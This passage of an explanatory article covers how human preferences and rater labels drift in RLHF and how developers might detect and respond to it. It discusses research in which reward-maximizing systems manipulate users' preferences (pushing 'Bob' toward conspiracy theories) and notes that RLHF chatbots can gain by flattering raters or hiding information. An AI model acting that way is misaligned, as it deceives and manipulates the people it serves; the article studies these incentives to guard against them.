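Accuracy falls slowly because random swaps, like careless answers, shrink a preference without reversing it. Swapping 20% of the labels shrinks the reward gap for a 70% preference from 0.85 to 0.49, but accuracy measures only which response scores higher. In the experiment, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it for the larger one. A monitor should therefore track reward gaps on the fixed pairs as well as accuracy.

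Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which fits the 0.9-point fall better than the 4.5-point one. A 4.5-point fall is far too large to be chance on 8,552 comparisons. Wu acknowledges that, in practice, developers rarely have a clean model for comparison.

The corruption was also harder to see in this test than it would be in use, because the test labels were clean. With 30% of training labels swapped, the reward model agreed with about 63% of clean labels. If the same fault affected 30% of the fresh labels, the model would agree with only about 55% of them, compared with about 67% before the fault. The monitoring routine would catch this drop if the fault began partway through, but would miss the fault if it had been there from the start.

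Errors on close pairs did more damage. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the reward model lost nearly all its signal. Raters are least consistent on these pairs, but in practice they would answer many at random rather than reverse every one.

### Isolating the cause

An alarm shows only that agreement has fallen. The easiest next step is to look up when the project last changed its raters, instructions, interface or chatbot. Developers can then test each possible cause by varying it and holding the others constant.

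| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed preferences | The same people, rested and using the original instructions, judge old pairs again | Answers move in a consistent direction, by more than within-session noise |
| New raters | Old and new raters judge the same pairs in the same week, with the same instructions | The groups differ, but returning raters repeat their earlier answers |
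| Tired or careless raters | The same raters judge similar pairs early and late in a session, including some with obvious answers | Mistakes on obvious pairs increase, then fall after a rest |
| New instructions | Randomly chosen halves of the same rater pool use the old and new instructions on the same pairs | The two halves differ |
| New kinds of output | The same raters judge old and new pairs in random order in one session | Agreement with the reward model falls only on the new pairs |

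Asking the same people to judge old pairs again holds both the raters and the outputs constant. But the raters who return may differ from those who have left, and may not share the preferences of the chatbot's users.

Several things can also change at once. Suppose a company switches contractors and revises its rating instructions in the same week, and the reward model's agreement with raters falls from 70% to 60%. The company could ask old and new raters to judge the same old pairs, with half of each group using the old instructions and half using the new ones. If agreement is about 70% for both groups under the old instructions and 60% for both under the new ones, the new instructions caused the drop. With 200 judgments for each combination of raters and instructions, the margin of error on a difference between two combinations is about 9 points, so a 10-point effect would be barely detectable.

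Language models are unreliable substitutes for human raters in the test for new instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the scoring criteria for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the conversations or the responses to them. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 17% of cases in one setup and 32% in another.

Small changes to a judge's prompt can also have large effects. Nesen and colleagues revised the response format and scoring instructions for o3 but kept the task descriptions the same. When they gave the revised prompt to GPT-5, its ability to separate good recommendations from bad fell from 0.84 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Developers should therefore store the exact prompt and criteria with every set of labels.

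### When the outputs change but preferences do not

A reward model can stop distinguishing between responses even when people's preferences haven't changed. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (AAAI 2025), Dou, Liu and colleagues sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a chatbot before and after training it with reinforcement learning. The reward model gave most pairs from the trained chatbot nearly equal scores. It had learned from the chatbot's early responses, and the later ones were different.

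Some of the narrowing may have been correct, because training also made the responses more alike. The measured similarity of responses to harmlessness prompts rose from 0.07 to 0.47. Asking raters to judge the new pairs would have shown whether people's preferences had also weakened.

MetaRM adapts the reward model without new labels. In each step, it first temporarily changes the reward model's parameters to widen the gaps between the scores for the current chatbot's responses. It then calculates the adjustment that would better fit the changed model to the original human comparisons, and applies that adjustment to the parameters from before the temporary change. As a result, the reward model learns most from the old comparisons that also help it tell new responses apart.

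In a test with 100 prompts per task, people preferred MetaRM's chatbot to one trained with standard PPO on 58% of harmlessness prompts and preferred the standard one on 18%. For helpfulness, the figures were 67% and 5%. Results on both tasks were worse after the fourth round of training than after the third.

The standard reward model and MetaRM had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original dataset, so this usual check did not reveal that they treated new responses differently.

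MetaRM is suitable only if the diagnosis is right and preferences have not changed. It widens the gaps between the scores of new responses regardless of which one people would prefer, and its only information about human preferences comes from old labels. If preferences had changed too, it would apply the outdated ones to the new responses. The alternative, which Dou and colleagues attribute to the developers of Llama 2 and DeepSeek, is to keep collecting comparisons as the chatbot changes. This costs more, but the new labels would also reflect any change in preferences.

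### Raters who tire during a session

Tiredness is easier to see in image labeling than in preference data because the correct answers are known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session.

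If every worker had a steady accuracy of 95%, chance would produce a fall that large in only about one of the 2,571. Most of the 18 declines are therefore probably real, although the measured accuracy of less accurate workers varies more by chance. Counting equally large improvements would show how many of the declines are due to chance, but Mou and colleagues report only declines.

Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. One of them fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120, recovered, and still passed nine of the ten checks. A few checks spread over a long session can easily miss a short lapse.

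Mou and colleagues use such patterns to improve learning to defer, in which a system answers a question or passes it to a person. The best rule is to pass on a question when the person is at least as likely as the system to be right. The person's likelihood of being right changes as they tire, so the researchers added a recurrent neural network, which processes events in order. The network receives each image along with whether the person was right on the latest question for which the system has feedback.

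In simulations based on three of the workers, this raised the combined accuracy of person and system by 0.9 to 3.3 points compared with ignoring time. Most of the gain came from learning when each worker's accuracy usually declined, since the simulated workers followed the same pattern in training and testing. Removing all feedback about the person's answers lowered combined accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but by at most 0.58 points in the reported cases. These results therefore support the method more strongly for predictable fatigue than for sudden lapses.

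This is harder to apply to preferences, because many comparisons have no correct answer. If a rater agrees with the reward model less often, they might be tired or might have changed their mind. Including comparisons with obvious answers throughout the session can help distinguish the two. If a rater starts getting those wrong, it makes sense to give them a break or put less weight on that part of the session. The system must still give them some comparisons to detect when they recover.

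### An audit for distress

Working conditions can change what raters prefer even when the raters remain attentive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who spend long periods with disturbing material may come to favor responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper calls a sustained change of this kind a rater state shift.

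Suppose 20% of labels come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The share of labels favoring that response rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to its reward gap. More labels from the same workforce would not remove this bias, and training can amplify it. Under the standard formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model, the log odds change by the reward gap divided by the penalty's strength. With a strength of 0.1, the extra 0.12 makes the odds in favor of the comforting response about 3.3 times as high.

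Shared working conditions also reduce independent evidence. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, their answers provide as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. The margin of error on a 50% share grows from 3 percentage points to 14.

Since datasets rarely record how raters feel, the audit looks for indirect signs:

- the recent share of distressing prompts
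- session length and gaps between judgments
- changes that coincide with new instructions, chatbot versions or contractor policies

Drift within sessions would suggest that the prompts affect raters. A delayed change after raters label dangerous content on another assignment would suggest that strain from that work carries over. The hypothesis loses support if the drift disappears after analysts account for topic, chatbot version and instructions.

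Outsiders usually cannot see rater records, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose testing the finished model. They would give it 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five responses to each. One measure is the ratio of sentences that validate the user's feelings to sentences that suggest a next step. If the hypothesis is correct, this ratio should be especially high for distressing prompts and ordinary for neutral questions.

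The audit has no results yet. Its planned pilot compares three versions of one open model. This could show whether the measures work, but not whether distressed raters caused any differences between them. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with little direct evidence from people who compare chatbot responses.

### Criteria that change with exposure

Raters can also change their standards as they see more outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift and reports it in nine software practitioners who graded a language model's attempts to list the well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two at first rejected any list that contained something other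 than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns.

One participant gave some outputs a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistent answers can therefore hide a change in criteria, which is another reason to make repeat questions hard to recognize.

Later studies found similar changes. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after reading outputs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators' judgments drifted over three rounds, and that evaluators tended to favor dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a scoring tool whose design assumes such changes. It helps people develop criteria from the outputs instead of asking for them in advance.

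Criteria do not always drift. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers in their study gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. These researchers rated every idea on the same eight qualities, which may have kept their standards stable, whereas the practitioners had to develop their own criteria.

Criteria drift would look like changed preferences in the diagnostic table, because in both cases the same people give different answers to the same pairs. To tell them apart, developers could recruit new raters and show a randomly chosen half of them 50 recent outputs. Both halves would then judge the old pairs under the original instructions. If only the half that saw the recent outputs gave the new answers, exposure to those outputs would be a likely explanation for the change.

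This would not show whether the new standard is better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* raises the question of whether such changes are genuine or just a response to the particular outputs people saw. Raters' explanations may not answer it, since many people in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they had not made.

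## Deciding which changes a system should follow

Even if checks rule out careless raters, new instructions and new kinds of output, and the same people really do want something different than before, developers still have to decide whether to follow the new preference. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight after a legitimate change, and using training methods that tolerate noisy labels when answers vary at random. But their kidney study showed that choices alone may not reveal why a preference changed.

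### Four preferences a system could serve

The simplest policy is to follow the latest preference, as non-stationary DPO does. This respects people's right to change their minds, and the person asking now is the one who will live with the result. But the latest preference may be temporary. For example, someone who has asked for help to quit smoking may still want a cigarette.

A system can reasonably follow an earlier preference when the person stated it to restrain their later self. For example, Alice might tell her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food because she foresees that she will ask for some. But a system that always followed earlier preferences would keep suggesting meat to someone who became a vegetarian last year.

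Averaging a person's preferences over time evens out moods and avoids relying on any single moment. If someone's taste in music varies from day to day, their average taste is a better guide than yesterday's. Averaging works badly after a lasting change. If someone became vegetarian a year ago, a meal planner that averaged their last two years would put meat on the menu half the time. Averaging also assumes that a reward of 5 meant the same last year as it does today, which choices alone cannot show.

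In principle, the best preference to follow is the one a person would endorse on reflection, because it excludes choices made out of tiredness, ignorance or temptation. But nobody can observe that preference, so a system has to guess. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers' ideal judges are fully informed, impartial and calm, and that real people giving feedback never fully meet those conditions. If a system refuses Alice's order because her "reflective self" would want salad, it may be overruling a considered decision to stop dieting.

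### When the system can change what people want

All four policies are harder to defend when the system itself affects preferences. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. A DR-MDP has a reward function R_θ for each state of mind θ that the person could be in, and its transition rule covers the person as well as the world:

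$$P(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid x_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here x is the situation and a is the system's action. Each reward function can score any step, even one taken while the person is in a different state of mind. For example, a sober person can have views about what a bartender should serve them once they are drunk.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his usual outlook. His two outlooks give the actions these rewards:

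| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing conspiracies earns −100 + 100, or 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing conspiracies earns 100. The system therefore gains by changing Bob whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, even though Bob, before the change, would hate the result.

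### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which reward function should count. The table shows each one applied to Bob over ten steps, starting from his usual outlook.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Advice for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Show conspiracies (800 against 100) | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
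| Final reward | The person at the end | Show conspiracies (1,000 against 100) | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in outdated wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with preferences kept on their natural course | Do nothing | Rules out helpful influence |
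| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose correctly |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Do nothing | May permit only inaction |

The name ParetoUD combines "unambiguous desirability", the condition in the table, with Pareto efficiency. Among the policies that meet the condition, ParetoUD picks one where any alternative that is better for one version of the person is worse for another.

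Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can therefore gain by flattering them or hiding information.

Maximizing real-time reward can even lead a system to influence a person in ways that every version of the person rejects. In another of the paper's examples, inaction scores 5 and influence scores 0 under the person's usual outlook, while inaction scores 25 and influence scores 20 under the influenced outlook. Inaction is 5 points better under both. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, but influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because the influenced person scores everything higher.

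Relying on the initial preference doesn't prevent influence either. In one example, Derek most wants to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. A system that maximizes his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to dislike it. A system that maximizes natural shifts reward or myopic reward also pushes him into poetry.

Diana is the most troubling example for anyone who wants a general formula. Tired and scrolling on her couch, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once energized she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob, so the advice in the table applies to her too. Under the notions that would get Diana to exercise, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. Privileged reward can handle both cases, but only if a designer has already decided which influence is good.

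Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can either allow only influence that no version of the person would object to, which may leave the system doing nothing, or judge for themselves which influence is acceptable and risk being wrong. ParetoUD sometimes permits action. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

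These toy examples, with rewards chosen by the researchers, prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person, which is far more information than any detector provides.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and propose limits on it. One limit applies to conflict between layers of preference, which range from momentary wants to lasting values. A detector could also distinguish these layers. If Alice orders more fast food but still says that health matters most to her, her momentary wants have changed but her values may not have. Another limit requires that people endorse what happened, judging by their final preferences. On its own, this limit has the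 same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist has no regrets. The proposal therefore depends on its other limits, including one on manipulation.

### What recency weighting can hide

A system that repeatedly retrains on recent feedback comes close to optimizing real-time reward, because it keeps adjusting to whatever people want at the time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content is available for them. A recommender that maximizes long-term engagement can therefore increase it by moving people toward those preferences.

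Suppose a video service satisfies documentary fans on 60% of visits and fans of short clips on 90%. If it starts showing a documentary fan only clips, it satisfies them on 40% of visits for 30 days, after which they prefer clips. With one visit a day, the service loses 20 percentage points a day relative to the original 60% for 30 days and then gains 30 points a day, so it breaks even on day 50. By then, with γ = 0.95 per day, feedback from before the switch to clips has only about 8% of the weight, so the reward model barely reflects this person's earlier preference for documentaries.

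This incentive comes from optimizing over a long period, not from discounting. But a system can acquire it without explicit planning. Some recommenders pick the item with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, and engineers retrain them on the results. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the same behavior as planning ahead. Optimizing for a shorter period would remove slow campaigns like the one in the example, but it favors clickbait, which gets immediate clicks but eventually loses users' trust.

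Feedback alone is not enough to determine whether the system caused a shift. Suppose two people both moved from documentaries to clips, one because a new baby left no free time and the other because the system showed only clips for a month. If their clicks are identical, any test that uses only clicks gives the same result for both. In the cumulative-sum test, each click is equally probable under the two explanations, so it adds ln 1, or zero, to the evidence for one over the other. To distinguish the two cases, a detector would need at least a record of what the system showed each person.

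Ignoring recent feedback does not solve the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems tied to people's historical preferences become increasingly misaligned as the world changes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose reward model comes from a time when its user, Charlie, endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

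The old preference may also be a product of influence. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the company collected its labels, a system that maximizes initial reward would keep showing him conspiracy content, and would pull him back if he lost interest. Retraining it every few months might not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy content each time.

### Comparing users with people outside the system

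Observing how preferences develop without the system is a better way to separate its influence from independent change. The DR-MDP framework defines influence as any difference from how the person's reward function would have evolved if the system had done nothing.

A company could withhold the feature from a randomly chosen group of people. Suppose that at the start, 40% of both users and this comparison group prefer clips. Six months later, the figure is 60% among users and 45% in the comparison group. About 5 points of the rise among users would probably have happened anyway, and the system caused the other 15. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on that effect is about 10 points.

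A comparison group would let a detector estimate the system's average effect on preferences, which it cannot do from feedback alone, but not identify which users changed because of the system. The estimate will also be too low if people in the comparison group pick up new tastes from friends who use the service. An effect of 15 points doesn't show that the influence was bad, since a comparison group for Diana's trainer would also reveal a large effect.

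Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a measure that could warn developers before they release a new recommender. They train a model on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would change under different recommenders, including one that shows items at random. They call the changes under random recommendations "natural preference shifts" and use them to approximate what would happen without a recommender. They then value each chosen item twice, once by the preferences the new recommender would produce and once by the natural ones. An item valued at 0.9 by the first and 0.4 by the second adds 0.5 to the measured distance between the two sets of preferences.

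In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed people's preferences toward the same point, and one trained for short-term engagement did so to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender with a penalty for unnatural shifts. Because the people were simulated, these figures are weak evidence about real services. The penalty also applies to harmless changes, such as when someone discovers opera through a good recommendation.

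### People who are still learning what they like

Some apparent shifts happen because people are finding out what they enjoy. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person and a robot choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value. In each round, the person requests an option based on past results. The robot sees the request and picks an option, possibly a different one. The person then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees.

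If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally makes mistakes, the robot can pick whatever they have requested most often. Its expected total loss then stays bounded, however many rounds they play.

A robot that follows the majority of a person's requests can fail permanently if the person is still learning what they like. Suppose a person enjoys tea on half of all days and would enjoy coffee on 80%, but has never tried coffee. There is a one in five chance that the first cup disappoints. If it does, a person who always requests the option with the best record so far goes back to tea, and the robot serves tea forever. The robot can avoid this by occasionally serving each option whatever the person requests, less and less often over time, provided that the person requests the option with the best record more than any other.

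Chan and colleagues tested robots with five kinds of simulated learner. Each test had four options and 50 rounds, and each round gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot allows for this kind of learning | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
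| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of human choice | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew what they liked was worse than no help for four of the five learners. Expecting the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. A robot trained for Thompson sampling lowered the first learner's score by 2.18 points. Real people may not follow any of these strategies, so the results are stronger evidence that robots should allow for learning than they are for any particular model of how people learn.

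To tell learning from a change in preference, a detector would need to record which options people have tried and, if possible, how much they liked them. Someone who switches to coffee soon after a first good cup is probably responding to new information. If their choices also become steadier with experience, learning is a likely explanation, and the system should give the early choices less weight.

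Helping people learn is a form of influence. In a version where the robot moved first, the trained robot began by trying options for the person, then watched what they chose and used what it had learned. This would count as influence in a comparison with people who had no robot, although most people would probably welcome it.

### Asking again after people have acted

People may also reassess an answer once they have used it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that prompts users for a rating straight after a chatbot conversation and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. In a two-week trial with eight people, BITE recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart.

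Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, 32 of them downward (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because the researchers tested five qualities and one result just under 0.05 could easily be chance. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068, which suggests that the test compared the few participants rather than the 71 conversations. The follow-up also asked whether people would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to revise their ratings.

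Participants' reasons for changing their ratings help in interpreting a shift. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then lowered their rating after learning that the policy was no longer in force. They had wanted accurate information all along, so the lower rating reflected what they had learned about the answer rather than a new preference. Others changed their ratings after trying the advice or checking it elsewhere.

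BITE does not determine whether immediate or later ratings are correct, but a detector could track them separately. If immediate ratings rise while later ones fall, a chatbot may be getting better at impressing people without becoming more useful.

*RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by simulating what happens after the interaction and collecting feedback based on the simulated outcome. This feedback depends less on predictions the AI may have distorted, though it does depend on the quality of the simulation. Hindsight can correct a mistaken belief about results, but it would not help Bob, who is happy with how things turned out.

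### A decision rule

No formula settles every case, but these steps put the checks in a sensible order:

1. Confirm the shift. If the cause is rater error, new instructions or different outputs, keep the old model and correct the data.
2. Look for an earlier instruction that the person meant to bind their later self, like Alice's. If there is one, keep following it for now, and ask at a calmer moment whether they want to cancel it.
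3. Check whether people have tried the alternatives. If they are still experimenting, keep the old model, let them try more options, and wait for their choices to settle.
4. Compare users with a group that did not have the system, and review what the system showed before the shift. If the change is mainly among users, keep the old model for that preference while someone investigates.
5. If the change seems independent of the system, ask a sample of the people affected to choose between the old behavior and the new one. Ask again after they have lived with the results.
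6. Retrain if they prefer the new behavior both times. Give recent feedback more weight only on the topics that changed, and save the old model in case the change proves temporary. If people disagree, offer a setting instead of retraining the model for everyone.

Step 5 is not worth the effort for small, reversible matters, such as the length of an answer. The system can follow the new preference and change back if people object.

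Step 4 is the hardest, because asking people may not resolve it. Bob would confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories, and Diana that she wants more nudges. Someone has to judge how the system changed them, including whether it told them the truth and whether they could easily have refused. Carroll and colleagues warn that companies' commercial incentives will often conflict with users' well-being, so people whose targets depend on engagement should not make this judgment.
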